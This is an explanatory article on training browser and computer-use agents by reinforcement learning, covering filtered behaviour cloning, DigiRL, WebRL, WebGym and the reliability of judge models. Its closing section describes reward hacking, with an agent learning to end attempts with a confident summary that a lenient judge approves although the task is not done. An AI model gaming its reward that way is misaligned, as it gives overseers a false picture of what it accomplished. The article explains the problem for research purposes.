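# Reinforcement learning for web and computer-use agents: DigiRL, WebRL and the move to on-policy training

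## What does it mean to train a browser or computer-use agent by reinforcement learning?

A computer-use agent is a program that operates software through the interface made for people. It takes an instruction in ordinary language, reads the screen, and outputs a click, some typing or a scroll. The computer carries out the action, the screen changes, and the cycle repeats. The agent's core is a language model, or a vision-language model that takes images as well as text. When the agent works only inside a browser, researchers call it a web agent.

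Developers train browser and computer-use agents in two broad ways. In behaviour cloning, they record people or scripts doing tasks and adjust the agent until it reproduces the recorded actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks itself, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent of January 2025 and ByteDance's UI-TARS series both went through a reinforcement learning stage.

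The usual reason for going beyond imitation is that errors compound. Even a model that copies demonstrations well sometimes clicks the wrong thing, and a wrong click can lead to a page no demonstrator visited, where the model has nothing to copy. For an error rate of ε per step and a task of H steps, Hu and colleagues give a worst-case loss that grows with H²ε, rather than the Hε one might expect. A model that practises on its own encounters those unfamiliar pages during training.

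### One task from start to finish

*WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent using the admin panel of a simulated online shop. The agent is told to list the cancelled orders whose recipient is Jennifer White, from highest total value to lowest. It clicks "Sales" in the left sidebar, then "Orders". It receives the orders page as simplified HTML in which every clickable element has a number. Its third output is a short comment followed by one line of code that clicks element 25, the "Clear all" button, presumably because the order list still had filters on it from an earlier visit. The agent still has to filter by status and name, sort by total, and stop.

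At each step, the model's input is the instruction, its earlier actions and the HTML of the current page. A placeholder stands in for each earlier page, because one page can take up thousands of tokens. Other agents work from images of the screen. The phone agent in *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou et al., 2024), for example, takes the last two screenshots and outputs the screen coordinates to tap. A third option is the accessibility tree, a compact list of the page's elements with their roles and text. If the elements are numbered, the agent can click one by choosing its number, whereas an agent using screenshots must also locate it on the screen.

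The possible actions are much the same everywhere: click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, choose from a dropdown, change tabs, go back or forward, and exit with an optional message. The attempt ends when the agent exits or runs out of steps. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), for instance, uses a limit of 30 steps on realistic sites and 15 on simple synthetic pages. The agent has to decide for itself when the task is done, although formal definitions often have the attempt end "when the task is accomplished". Agents often fail by stopping too early on the wrong page.

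An automatic check then scores the attempt. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds. If the task is to answer a question, the check compares the agent's answer with a reference string. If it is to reach a page, the check compares the final web address with the correct one. If it is to change something, a script inspects the site afterwards. For Jennifer White's orders, a checker could examine the final address or the rows on display. Either way, the score is 1 or 0, with no partial credit.

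### The same task in formal terms

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and the *action* $a_t$ is what the agent does there. The *policy* $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, I)$ is the model, which assigns a probability to every possible action given the state and the instruction $I$. Since the model writes its actions as text, the probability of "click element 25" is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A *trajectory*, or rollout, is the full record of one attempt, from the first click on "Sales" to the final score, which is called the *outcome reward*. The goal of training is to raise the expected outcome reward, which equals the success rate when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

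Two further quantities do most of the work in the algorithms. The *value function* is the reward the policy can expect from a given state onwards:

$$V(s_h, I) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{T} r(s_t, a_t, I)\Big]$$

Every term except the last is zero, so $V$ is the chance of eventual success. (Some methods also discount distant rewards. With the factor of 0.9 that Qi and colleagues use, a success ten steps away counts for about 0.35.) The *advantage* of an action is the expected reward after taking it, minus the value of the state:

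$$A(s_t, a_t, I) = Q(s_t, a_t, I) - V(s_t, I)$$

Here $Q$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a_t$ now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose that from the orders page, with the old filters still on, the current policy succeeds 40 times in 100. The value of that state is 0.4. If the policy succeeds 60 times in 100 after clicking "Clear all", that click has an advantage of 0.2. If it succeeds only 10 times in 100 after clicking "Dashboard", that click has an advantage of −0.3. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, and the algorithms differ largely in how they estimate them.

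With an advantage in hand, the basic update is short. Policy-gradient methods change the model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I)\Big]$$

which makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Behaviour cloning uses the same gradient of the log-probability, but gives every recorded action a weight of 1 and takes its states from the recordings. So the border between the two is thinner than the names suggest. If the weight is the raw outcome, 1 or 0, failed attempts drop out of the sum and the agent just imitates its successes. *WebGym* (2026), a large training environment for visual web agents, relies on an update of exactly this form, as a simple kind of reinforcement learning that is equivalent to online filtered behaviour cloning.

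Treating the web page as the state is a simplification, because the state is everything that determines what happens next. Hu and colleagues include application memory, files, databases and the network in it. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* that a screenshot shows only the foreground application, while the state covers every running process. In the shop, the dashboard doesn't show that the order list has old filters on it, so the agent finds out only when it opens the list. Theorists call such a problem a partially observable Markov decision process. The agent receives an observation $o_t$ that reveals part of $s_t$, and a good policy has to use the history of observations and actions as well as the latest observation.

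Papers define the state differently. Li and Huang (2025), in *A Survey on GUI Agents with Foundation Models Enhanced by Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the screen capture alone. Qi and colleagues add the list of past actions. Wei and colleagues describe the problem as partially observable but still write the page as the state, $s_t$. Treating the page as the state is harmless for most purposes, but a value function that takes only the current page as input will give the same estimate for two situations that look alike but have different chances of success.

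### Offline or online, off-policy or on-policy

Training is *offline* when it uses a fixed dataset and *online* when the agent makes new attempts during training. Methods also differ in whose attempts the model learns from. *On-policy* methods learn only from attempts by the current policy, or by one almost identical to it, while *off-policy* methods also learn from those of earlier versions of the model, other models or people. An agent that makes new attempts every day but also trains on last month's is both online and off-policy.

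Papers often confuse a training algorithm with the way its data is collected. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high advantage. In their comparison of methods, Wei and colleagues mark AWR as lacking trial and error and DigiRL as having it, although DigiRL is itself a variant of AWR. The difference is in how the two were run, since Qi and colleagues trained their AWR baseline on a fixed batch of attempts but let DigiRL collect new ones. Because the AWR baseline started from the same model that produced the batch, its first update was both offline and on-policy, and training became more off-policy as the model changed. Hu and colleagues avoid this confusion by classifying methods according to when the agent interacts with its environment, and treating the algorithm and the source of the data as separate questions.

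| Method | Does training collect new attempts? | Whose attempts does it learn from? |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No (offline) | People's or scripts' (off-policy) |
| DigiRL | Not at first, then yes (offline-to-online) | Stored and new attempts (off-policy) |
| WebRL | Yes, after a behaviour-cloning stage | New attempts plus stored successes (off-policy) |
| WebAgent-R1 | Yes, after a behaviour-cloning stage | The current policy's (on-policy) |

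"Offline-to-online" literally describes all of the last three rows, since each begins with fixed data. WebAgent-R1 differs in the right-hand column. WebRL may mix in up to twice as much old experience as new, so up to two thirds of its training data in a phase can be old.

The case for on-policy data is that it matches what the agent does now. Wei and colleagues imagine an agent that must log out of an account and then edit that account's profile. Training data from an earlier version that never logged out would contain no example of logging back in, which the second task now requires. However, a store of old attempts could just as well contain the missing login. Qi and colleagues argue against on-policy algorithms because they need a great many attempts, which are slow and expensive on websites. The better choice depends on how much time and money each attempt takes.

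### Late rewards, slow pages, few checks

Qi and colleagues count about ten steps on average in the reference solutions for WebArena, a widely used set of simulated websites. Hu and colleagues give a range of 50 to 200 for interface tasks in general. If a single wrong action fails the task, an agent that chooses correctly 90% of the time completes a ten-step task only 35% of the time, and one that chooses correctly 80% of the time completes it 11% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that several of these papers train, completed 4.8% of the test tasks before any training, so about 95 of its first 100 attempts would have received no reward. A zero also carries little information, because an agent that clears the filters, finds Jennifer White and then sorts the wrong way gets the same score as one that never leaves the dashboard. Working out which actions led to success or failure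 is called the *credit assignment* problem.

The attempts are also slow. Hu and colleagues report that a single step takes between half a second and two seconds, mostly because of network and rendering delays. At one second per step, a million ten-step attempts would keep one browser busy for 116 days. Running many copies in parallel helps, and Bai and colleagues used up to 64 Android emulators. But agents that share a web server can interfere with each other, a problem that *WEBSERV* (2025) identifies in WebAgent-R1's set-up. If one agent changes an order while another is listing orders, the second may fail even if it made no mistake.

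Real sites also change. Bai and colleagues trained an agent on attempts from 1 to 3 June 2024, then followed two copies of it, one frozen and one still training, on shopping tasks from 7 to 11 June. The frozen copy gradually got worse, while the other held its level. This test shows that drift is real, but it covered only one agent over a few days, so it is weak evidence of how fast drift usually happens.

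The third shortage is of tasks with a trustworthy check, because somebody has to write each check. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had two people annotate every reference answer, with a third to settle disagreements, and three of the authors programmed the remaining checks. This produced 812 tasks from 241 templates, which is very few for a training set. Even careful checks go wrong. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human reviewers went through all 165 tasks of a popular subset and raised the measured success rate of GPT 5.5 agents by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, or 9 to 14 tasks, depending on the set-up. Such errors make an agent look worse than it is in an evaluation, but they do more harm in training, because the agent gets a reward of zero for doing the right thing.

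### The test beds

MiniWoB and its extension MiniWoB++ consist of small synthetic pages that each test one skill, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or dragging an item. Android in the Wild is a dataset of about 715,000 recorded phone trajectories. Bai and colleagues took instructions from it, such as looking up a particular headset on a shopping site, and had their agent carry them out on live emulators.

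WebArena runs on self-hosted copies of a shop, a shop's admin panel, a discussion forum, a GitLab code-hosting site and a map. Experimenters can reset these copies to the same starting point, which no live site allows. When WebArena appeared in 2023, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks and people completed 78.24%. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) introduced WebArena-Lite, which keeps 165 of the tasks, drops those that span several sites, and repairs 30 by hand. It adds 1,186 training examples that scripts generated from about 40 task prototypes. Wei and colleagues test on the 165 tasks and train on the other 647 from WebArena. Since WebArena's tasks come from shared templates, some training tasks may differ from a test task only in a name or a date, and this similarity may partly explain a high score.

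OSWorld, from 2024, covers full desktops. It has 369 tasks in office programs, browsers and file managers, and scripts check the machine's state after each task. OSWorld-Verified, a 2025 revision, repairs faulty tasks and checks, so scores on the two are not interchangeable. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Scripts can't access those sites' databases, so a person or another model has to judge the result.

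### On-policy training came first

Researchers used reinforcement learning to train web agents before those agents were built on language models. World of Bits, by Shi and colleagues in 2017, introduced the MiniWoB pages and showed that a small neural network could learn to use them by trial and error. Such networks tended to overfit to the layout of particular pages and had little ability to interpret instructions. Late rewards also made them hard to train, because random clicking almost never completes a form.

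In 2018 Liu and colleagues proposed workflow-guided exploration, which derives loose outlines from a demonstration, such as "click a text box, then type something", and limits the agent to exploring actions that fit an outline. The agent then succeeds far more often while exploring, and those successes train the final policy. In 2022 Humphreys and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with about 2.4 million human demonstrations and reached average human performance on MiniWoB++. Their agent saw the page's underlying text as well as its pixels. Performance fell by 75% without the text, which Sager and colleagues connect to the unrealistically tidy HTML of the MiniWoB++ pages. In the following years, text-based agents succeeded less than 10% of the time on realistic websites.

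Bai and colleagues estimate that earlier on-policy work on MiniWoB++ used around a million trajectories, against about a thousand for DigiRL. These figures don't compare the algorithms on equal terms, because DigiRL started from a pretrained vision-language model with 1.3 billion parameters that had already learned from human demonstrations on phones, and the older agents did not. Later online methods also start from models with prior training. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains small vision-language models in live browsers, first fine-tunes them on a small set of trajectories from a stronger open model, because small general-purpose models often lack the knowledge of websites they need to start learning by trial and error.

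## How far does imitating an agent's own successes go?

Human demonstrations mostly show people doing a task correctly, so a model trained to copy them gets few examples of mistakes or recoveries. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 1,500 trajectories from 12 agents on OSWorld and compared the agents' mistakes with those in three training datasets. The mistakes in the datasets were mainly slips that show up at once, such as a click in the wrong place. The agents also planned badly or misjudged how much of the task they had finished, and those errors often surfaced only several steps later.

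To test whether agents can recover from mistakes, Bu and colleagues replay a real mistake, sometimes with up to five further steps, and then hand control to an agent. OpenCUA-7B, a model trained on human demonstrations, completed 40.7% of tasks when it took over right after the mistake and 19.0% when it took over five steps later. Other models declined steeply too, so training on demonstrations is probably not the only cause. Demonstrations can also be wrong. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked a sample from Android in the Wild and found that about 36% of the human attempts had failed because people stopped early, did the wrong task or got a detail wrong.

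### The procedure

Filtered behaviour cloning trains the model on its own attempts instead:

1. Sample some tasks and let the current model attempt them, with enough randomness that its attempts differ.
2. Have a judge mark each attempt 1 or 0.
3. Discard the attempts marked 0.
4. Fine-tune the model to reproduce its outputs in the remaining attempts.
5. Go back to step 1 with the updated model.

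Papers also call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning or reinforced fine-tuning, and some run the steps only once. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most common way to train computer-use agents. The method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, because otherwise the filter leaves nothing to imitate.

### Why it is a policy gradient

Write $p_\theta(\tau \mid I)$ for the probability that the policy produces trajectory $\tau$ on task $I$, and $R(\tau)$ for the outcome reward. The success rate on the task is

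$$J_I(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau \mid I)\, R(\tau)$$

Because $\nabla p = p \,\nabla \log p$, its gradient is the expected value of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau \mid I)$ over the policy's own attempts. The probability of a trajectory is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the policy was to choose each action, and how likely the computer was to respond as it did. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the computer's responses don't depend on $\theta$, so only the policy's terms remain:

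$$\nabla_\theta J_I = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I)\Big]$$

This is REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient rule, without a baseline. (A baseline is a number, such as the average reward, that one subtracts from $R$ so that poor attempts get a negative weight.) If $R$ is 0 or 1, failures drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta J_I = J_I(\theta)\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, I) \,\Big|\, R(\tau) = 1\Big]$$

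The expectation on the right is the behaviour-cloning gradient on successful trajectories, and the factor in front changes only the step size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, describes both ordinary and rejection-sampling fine-tuning as policy gradients that differ in their data source, reward and weighting.

With many tasks, the factor $J_I$ differs between tasks. A pool of all the successes contains each task in proportion to its success rate, so imitating the whole pool still follows the gradient of the average success rate. Keeping only one success per task removes the factor, and training then follows the gradient of the average *logarithm* of the success rate, which gives hard tasks more weight.

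### When the data is old

The equivalence strictly holds only for the first update after the attempts are collected. After that, the data comes from an older policy $\mu$, and a correct gradient would weight each success by $p_\theta(\tau \mid I)/p_\mu(\tau \mid I)$. These ratios vary a lot. If the new policy is 10% more likely to take each of ten recorded actions, the ratio is about 2.6.

Filtered behaviour cloning omits the ratios and therefore optimises a different objective. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that it minimises the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, from the old policy's successes to the new policy. Ideally, the new policy would reproduce those successes in the same proportions. Further training on the same data can't add a solution that the old policy never found, so progress requires new attempts. An improved policy also needs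 fewer attempts to produce each success, because fewer are rejected.

Ignoring failures does make training on old data stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that an objective with only positive examples has an upper bound. Giving a stored failure a negative weight removes that bound, because the optimiser can keep raising the objective by lowering the failure's log-probability indefinitely, which risks ruining the model.

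### What the filter discards and what it keeps

Suppose an agent completes one task 90% of the time and another 5% of the time, and attempts each 100 times. About 90 of the 95 successes will come from the easier task. The harder task contributes only five, and the agent learns nothing from its 95 failures, even if they all went wrong at the same button. He and colleagues list both problems, overfitting to easy tasks and the lack of a negative signal. They add that imitation makes the model reproduce the reasoning it wrote before each action, although other reasoning might have led to the same action.

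Imitating a successful trajectory gives every step the same weight. An agent that opens the wrong menu, goes back and then finishes the task learns to go back, which is useful, but it also learns to open the wrong menu. Bu and colleagues therefore filter individual steps. Two further models check whether each step fits the plan and was carried out correctly, and the agent trains on the steps that pass, including those from failed attempts. The incorrect steps stay in the agent's input as history, so it can still learn to recover from them.

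Another remedy is to turn failures into successes before filtering. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves snapshots of the machine during an attempt. If the attempt fails, a stronger model finds the step where it went wrong, and the agent resumes from the last good snapshot with a hint. On synthetic tasks that combine 50 operations across eight applications, this method succeeded 18.7% of the time, while restarting from scratch never succeeded. But the final trajectory omits the failed branch, so it contains no example of the agent noticing and undoing a mistake.

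### The first experiments, in 2024

Pan and colleagues gave an early demonstration on phones. On iOS, they started from CogAgent, a vision-language model trained mostly on websites and Android. They collected 737 trajectories on 80 tasks and tested on 52 others. Their judge classified each step as completing the task, making progress, or not helping. They trained on the steps that completed the task or made progress, whatever the outcome of the whole attempt. On Android, they used a smaller model, Auto-UI-base, with 560 training tasks and 96 test tasks.

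| Test tasks completed | Before training | Own attempts, unfiltered | Own attempts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS (52 tasks) | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Android (96 tasks) | 15 | 18.9 ± 1.0 | 26.0 ± 0.8 |

The middle column shows that some of the gain came without any filter. This is a little odd, because in theory the expected gradient is zero when a model imitates all of its own fresh attempts. Perhaps fine-tuning made the models more consistent. On iOS, the filter itself accounts for three tasks out of 52, which could easily be chance. The Android result is more convincing because it averages three training runs and the filter adds about seven tasks.

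In *AutoWebGLM*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter web agent on its own whole successful trajectories as the last stage of training. For WebArena, they wrote new tasks by hand, sampled 64 attempts at each and kept about 240 successes. Fine-tuning on these raised the success rate from 8.5% to 18.2%. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model on about 15,000 MiniWoB++ successes raised its success rate from 80.8% to 89.3%. Much of the WebArena gain may be specific to the kinds of task the agent practised, because Lai and colleagues built those tasks from WebArena's own templates.

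Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, removed the need for people to write practice tasks. A model receives the name of a website, or a few screenshots of it, and proposes tasks. The agent tries them on the live site, and a judge uses the last three screenshots and the final answer to decide whether it succeeded. Some proposed tasks are impossible, such as finding cinema showtimes on OpenStreetMap. These waste attempts, but they stay out of the training data if the judge correctly marks them as failures.

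The agents were LLaVA-1.6 models with 7 and 34 billion parameters, first trained on trajectories from Claude 3 Sonnet. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, practice raised the smaller model from 14.9% to 22.3% and the larger from 22.2% to 33.0%. On 85 websites where the agents had not practised, the smaller model gained 7.2 points and the larger 5.3. The smaller model also improved from 18.0% to 24.6% on a simplified WebArena, where programs check the result. This suggests that it had not merely learned to satisfy Claude 3 Sonnet, which judged both the training attempts and the WebVoyager test.

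The agents were also not just learning from a more skilled agent. When Qwen2-VL-7B both proposed the tasks and judged the attempts, the smaller model still reached 23.1% on the simplified WebArena, although Qwen2-VL-7B could complete only 7.5% of those tasks itself. Qwen2-VL-7B was evidently better at recognising successful attempts than at completing the tasks.

Step-level filtering left the agent worse than before when the PAE team had Claude 3 Sonnet judge each step and trained on all the approved ones. The judge was too lenient and often reported progress that hadn't happened. Pan and colleagues got the opposite result with a judge whose step judgements people had agreed with in 43 of 50 cases, so the difference is probably due to the quality of the judge. Filtering by step can recover more from each attempt, but it requires many more correct judgements.

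### WebGym: the same rule with 292,092 tasks

*WebGym* tests the method on a much larger scale. Its team merged ten existing task collections and had GPT-4o write a list of facts to verify for each task. Tasks with one to three facts count as easy, four to six as medium, and seven or more as hard. GPT-4o also split large tasks into smaller ones by dropping groups of facts. The resulting 292,092 training tasks cover 127,645 websites, but about 80% are easy, and 20 websites account for around half of them, mostly through tasks that PAE had generated. The 1,167 test tasks each come from a different website, and none of those sites appears in training.

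An attempt earns a reward of 1 only if the judge confirms every fact and finds the agent's answer supported by the screenshots. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, then imitates its successes, except for steps that left the screen unchanged. Training draws on the last four rounds of attempts, favoring recent ones, and uses each sample about twice. The data is therefore slightly old, so the method matches REINFORCE only approximately.

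Success on the unseen websites rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-4o scored 27.1% with the same memory prompt, and GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a subset of 300 tasks. The comparison runs indicate where the gain came from:

| Training run | Easy : medium : hard | Best test success |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the topic areas removed | 2 : 5 : 3 | 31.0% |
| No running memory in the prompt | 2 : 5 : 3 | 31.5% |
| Steps with no effect kept | 2 : 5 : 3 | 33.0% |
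| Reference run | 2 : 5 : 3 | 34.5% |
| Medium tasks only | 0 : 1 : 0 | 35.0% |
| Easy tasks only | 1 : 0 : 0 | 36.9% |
| Uniform sampling of all tasks | 25 : 5 : 1 | 38.2% |
| Uniform sampling, shorter attempts | 25 : 5 : 1 | 42.9% |

Variety mattered even when tasks were plentiful. The run with half of the topic areas lost 3.5 points, although it had about 150,000 tasks to choose from and used only 36,000 attempts. Easy tasks were less of a problem than the arithmetic of the filter suggests. They span many more websites than the hard ones, and the reference run, which favoured harder tasks, began to get worse after roughly 36,000 attempts, apparently because it repeated the same few tasks too often. On the hard test tasks, though, uniform sampling was not clearly better than using easy tasks alone.

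The largest single gain came from cutting the step limits for the three difficulty levels from 15, 30 and 45 to 10, 20 and 30. *WebGym* hypothesizes that a tight limit excludes attempts that succeed only after many unnecessary steps. That fits the weakness described above, because training that reinforces every step of a success also reinforces the useless ones, and shorter successes contain fewer of them.

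These figures are slightly overstated because each is the highest point on a run's test curve, and most settings had only one run. With 1,167 test tasks, the sampling error is about 1.4 points, so the 1.3-point difference between easy-only and uniform sampling means little. The overall rise of 16.7 points is far too large to be sampling error. It shows that the simple rule works on a strong recent model and carries over to new websites. It doesn't show whether a rule that also learns from failures would do better, because *WebGym* left out negative weights for stability and speed, although it expected them to help. In *Agent Q* (2024), an earlier project on web agents, fine-tuning on filtered successes mostly did worse than the alternatives.

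### Where the gains run out

Developers have recently tended to start with imitation and then use another method. *EvoCUA* (2026), for example, fine-tunes on successes to establish basic skills, then compares failed attempts with successful ones at the step where they diverge.

Yu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model in three rounds of imitation on verified trajectories, from a set of tasks that grew to about 115,000. By the third round, gains on simpler tasks had nearly stopped. They then switched to a variant of GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same task and so learns from failures too. Scores rose by about 15 points on each of two harder benchmarks, to 36.9% on OSWorld 2.0 and 25.0% on Agents' Last Exam. The last stage also used its own selection of about 12,000 high-quality tasks, so the change of algorithm may not account for the whole gain.

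The imitation rounds relied on outside help. Yu and colleagues took many tasks from instructional videos and used a strong model to annotate the data and diagnose failures. When the model in training did the annotation and diagnosis instead, with each version preparing the data for the next, it still improved, but by much less.

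## Who decides whether a task was completed?

Filtered behaviour cloning and the reinforcement learning methods that go beyond it need a verdict on whether each attempt completed the task. The verdict can come from a hand-written check for the task, a general model prompted to act as a judge, or an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained to judge attempts.

| Source of the verdict | Input | Cost | Tasks it can cover |
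|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written check | The agent's answer, the final web address, files or a database | A person's time for each task, then almost nothing per attempt | Those with a definite result, in software that a script can inspect |
| Prompted general model | The instruction with screenshots or page text, often the actions too | No training; around a cent per attempt for GPT-4.1 | Any whose result shows on the screen |
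| Trained ORM | Much the same | Thousands of labelled attempts, then the hardware to run it | The same in principle, but it may be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks |

### What hand-written checks miss

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three weaknesses of hand-written checks. A check can't list every valid answer, and for a task such as drawing a picture there is no reference answer to compare with. Each application needs its own parser, which may stop working after an update. On live websites the correct answer also changes, for example when the task is to find the name of a company's CEO and the company appoints a new one.

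These weaknesses show up in AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent attempts labeled by people. The rules passed only 55.9% of the attempts that people judged successful, and 16.2% of the attempts that passed were failures. The rules rejected about four successes for every failure they passed. Wan and colleagues ran OpenAI's Codex agent as a judge on about 1,000 attempts from another collection. Its verdicts differed from those of the rules on 71 attempts, and people who re-checked those attempts blind agreed with Codex more often than with the rules.

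### DigiRL's judge and its 2.8% error

For DigiRL, Bai and colleagues prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro with a few example attempts and human verdicts on them, then had it decide whether the phone's current screen showed a completed task. They used the same judge for all their tasks. They also made the tasks easier to judge by limiting the shopping set to five websites and three operations: opening a site, searching it and selecting a result.

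Bai and colleagues compared each agent's success rate according to the judge with its success rate according to people, and for almost every agent the two differed by less than 3 percentage points. They report an average error rate of 2.8% for the judge, but because they compared success rates, this figure should not be read as about three wrong verdicts in a hundred.

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out in such a comparison. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 96 tasks. If the judge rejects 10 of those successes and approves 10 of the 36 failures, it still reports 60 successes. The gap is zero, although 20 of the 96 verdicts, or 21%, are wrong. In general, let $p$ be the true success rate, $e_+$ the share of successes that the judge rejects, and $e_-$ the share of failures that it approves. Then

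$$\text{gap} = \big|(1-p)\,e_- - p\,e_+\big|, \qquad \text{error per trajectory} = (1-p)\,e_- + p\,e_+$$

The gap can't exceed the error per trajectory, so 2.8% is a lower limit on the error.

The comparison does give some evidence about individual verdicts, though, because the agents' success rates on the General tasks ranged from about 14% to 72%. If $e_+$ and $e_-$ were the same for every agent, the gap could stay within 3 points across that range only if their sum was roughly 10% or less. Agents fail in different ways, so $e_+$ and $e_-$ may vary between them, but Gemini was probably still a fairly good judge of these short tasks.

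An automatic evaluator can be good enough for comparing agents if its overall success rates are close to those from human evaluation. Training uses its verdict on each trajectory, so individual errors matter more. *Weblica* (2026), which introduces a set of training environments for visual web agents, reports that GPT-4o agreed with human evaluations 88% of the time when given the task, the actions and the screenshots.

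### WebRL's trained judge

Qi and colleagues needed a judge because WebRL generates new tasks during training, and nobody has written checks for those. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its input is the instruction, the agent's past actions and the HTML of the final page. Like the agent, it doesn't receive the earlier pages. The prompt asks for YES or NO, and the reward depends on which word the model considers more likely:

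$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P(\text{YES} \mid I, a_{1:T}, s_T) > P(\text{NO} \mid I, a_{1:T}, s_T) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(Here $s_T$ stands for the final page alone.)

The ORM's training data came from WebArena-Lite's training examples, each of which has an instruction, a trajectory and a check. Qi and colleagues reworded the instructions, swapped details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checks to match. They ran several agents on the new tasks and used the checks to label the attempts, which brought the total to 12,200 samples. The ORM therefore learned to predict the result of a hand-written check, and WebRL used it on tasks that had no check.

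| Accuracy (%) | ORM | GPT-4-Turbo, same input | GPT-4-Turbo with screenshot captions | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Lite test set, labelled by its checks | 80.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| 100 attempts, labelled by people | 79.4 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 70.5 |

The first row favours the ORM, which was trained on results from the same kind of check, including its errors. The human labels give a similar result, which makes this less of a concern. But with only 100 attempts, each figure has a sampling error of about 4 points, so a lead of six to nine points isn't conclusive.

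A judge's accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the attempts succeeded. After behaviour cloning, Llama-3.1-8B completed 20.6% of the WebArena-Lite test tasks, so a judge that always answered NO would be 79.4% accurate but useless for training.

### Why an 80% judge can be wrong half the time

Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on successes and 80% of the time on failures. If an agent succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, the judge approves 16 of the 20 successes. It also approves 16 of the 80 failures, so half of the attempts it approves are failures. The general formula is

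$$\text{share of approvals that are failures} = \frac{(1-p)\,e_-}{(1-p)\,e_- + p\,(1-e_+)}$$

| Agent's success rate | Successes approved, per 100 attempts | Failures approved, per 100 attempts | Failures among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 19 | 83% |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 40% | 32 | 12 | 27% |
| 60% | 48 | 8 | 14% |

The problem is therefore worst at the start of training, when the agent rarely succeeds, which is one more reason for a warm start. A stricter judge can also be better for filtering for this reason. At a 20% success rate, a judge that approves only 5% of failures but misses 35% of successes would approve 13 successes and 4 failures in 100 attempts. The agent would need more attempts to collect the same number of successes, but under a quarter of its training examples would be failures.

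### Correcting for random errors

If a judge's errors are random, they weaken the training signal without changing its direction. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, treat the judge in this way. Write $r^*$ for the true outcome and $\tilde r$ for the verdict. On average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = e_- + D\,r^*, \qquad D = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

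As long as $D$ is positive, successes still earn more than failures on average. Solving for $r^*$ gives a corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{D}$$

For the 80% judge, $D$ is 0.6, so an approved attempt gets a reward of 1.33 and a rejected one gets −0.33. Over many attempts, true successes average 1 and true failures average 0, as they should.

Sumyk and Kosovan used Qwen2-VL-7B as the judge, with no extra training, and gave it only the instruction and the final screenshot. Such a judge takes little compute to run, but it can't detect a mistake that the last screen doesn't show. They wrote 7,560 tasks across macOS, Windows and Linux and set aside a third of them, with true outcomes labelled, to estimate $e_+$ and $e_-$ for each system. The method therefore needs labels before training, though not during it.

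With a separate agent for each operating system, the success rate rose from 8.4% to 20.3% on a macOS benchmark, from 33.1% to 44.2% on a Windows one, and from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld. The average gain was 12.6 points over the untrained agents and 5.1 points over agents trained on the uncorrected verdicts.

The correction only shifts and rescales the reward, so it isn't obvious why it helped so much. Sumyk and Kosovan trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO already subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, which should cancel most of the shift, and the rescaling acts rather like a larger step size. Some of the 5.1-point gain may come from stronger updates or from chance.

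The correction also assumes that the error rates stay fixed, but during training an agent's failures shift towards the kinds that the judge approves.

### When the agent learns the judge's mistakes

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the measured reward without achieving the task. Suppose a judge tends to approve any attempt that ends with a confident summary. The update then makes such endings more common in the next batch, whether or not the task is done. The agent can learn to exploit this error because it is consistent, so it doesn't average out over many attempts as random errors do.

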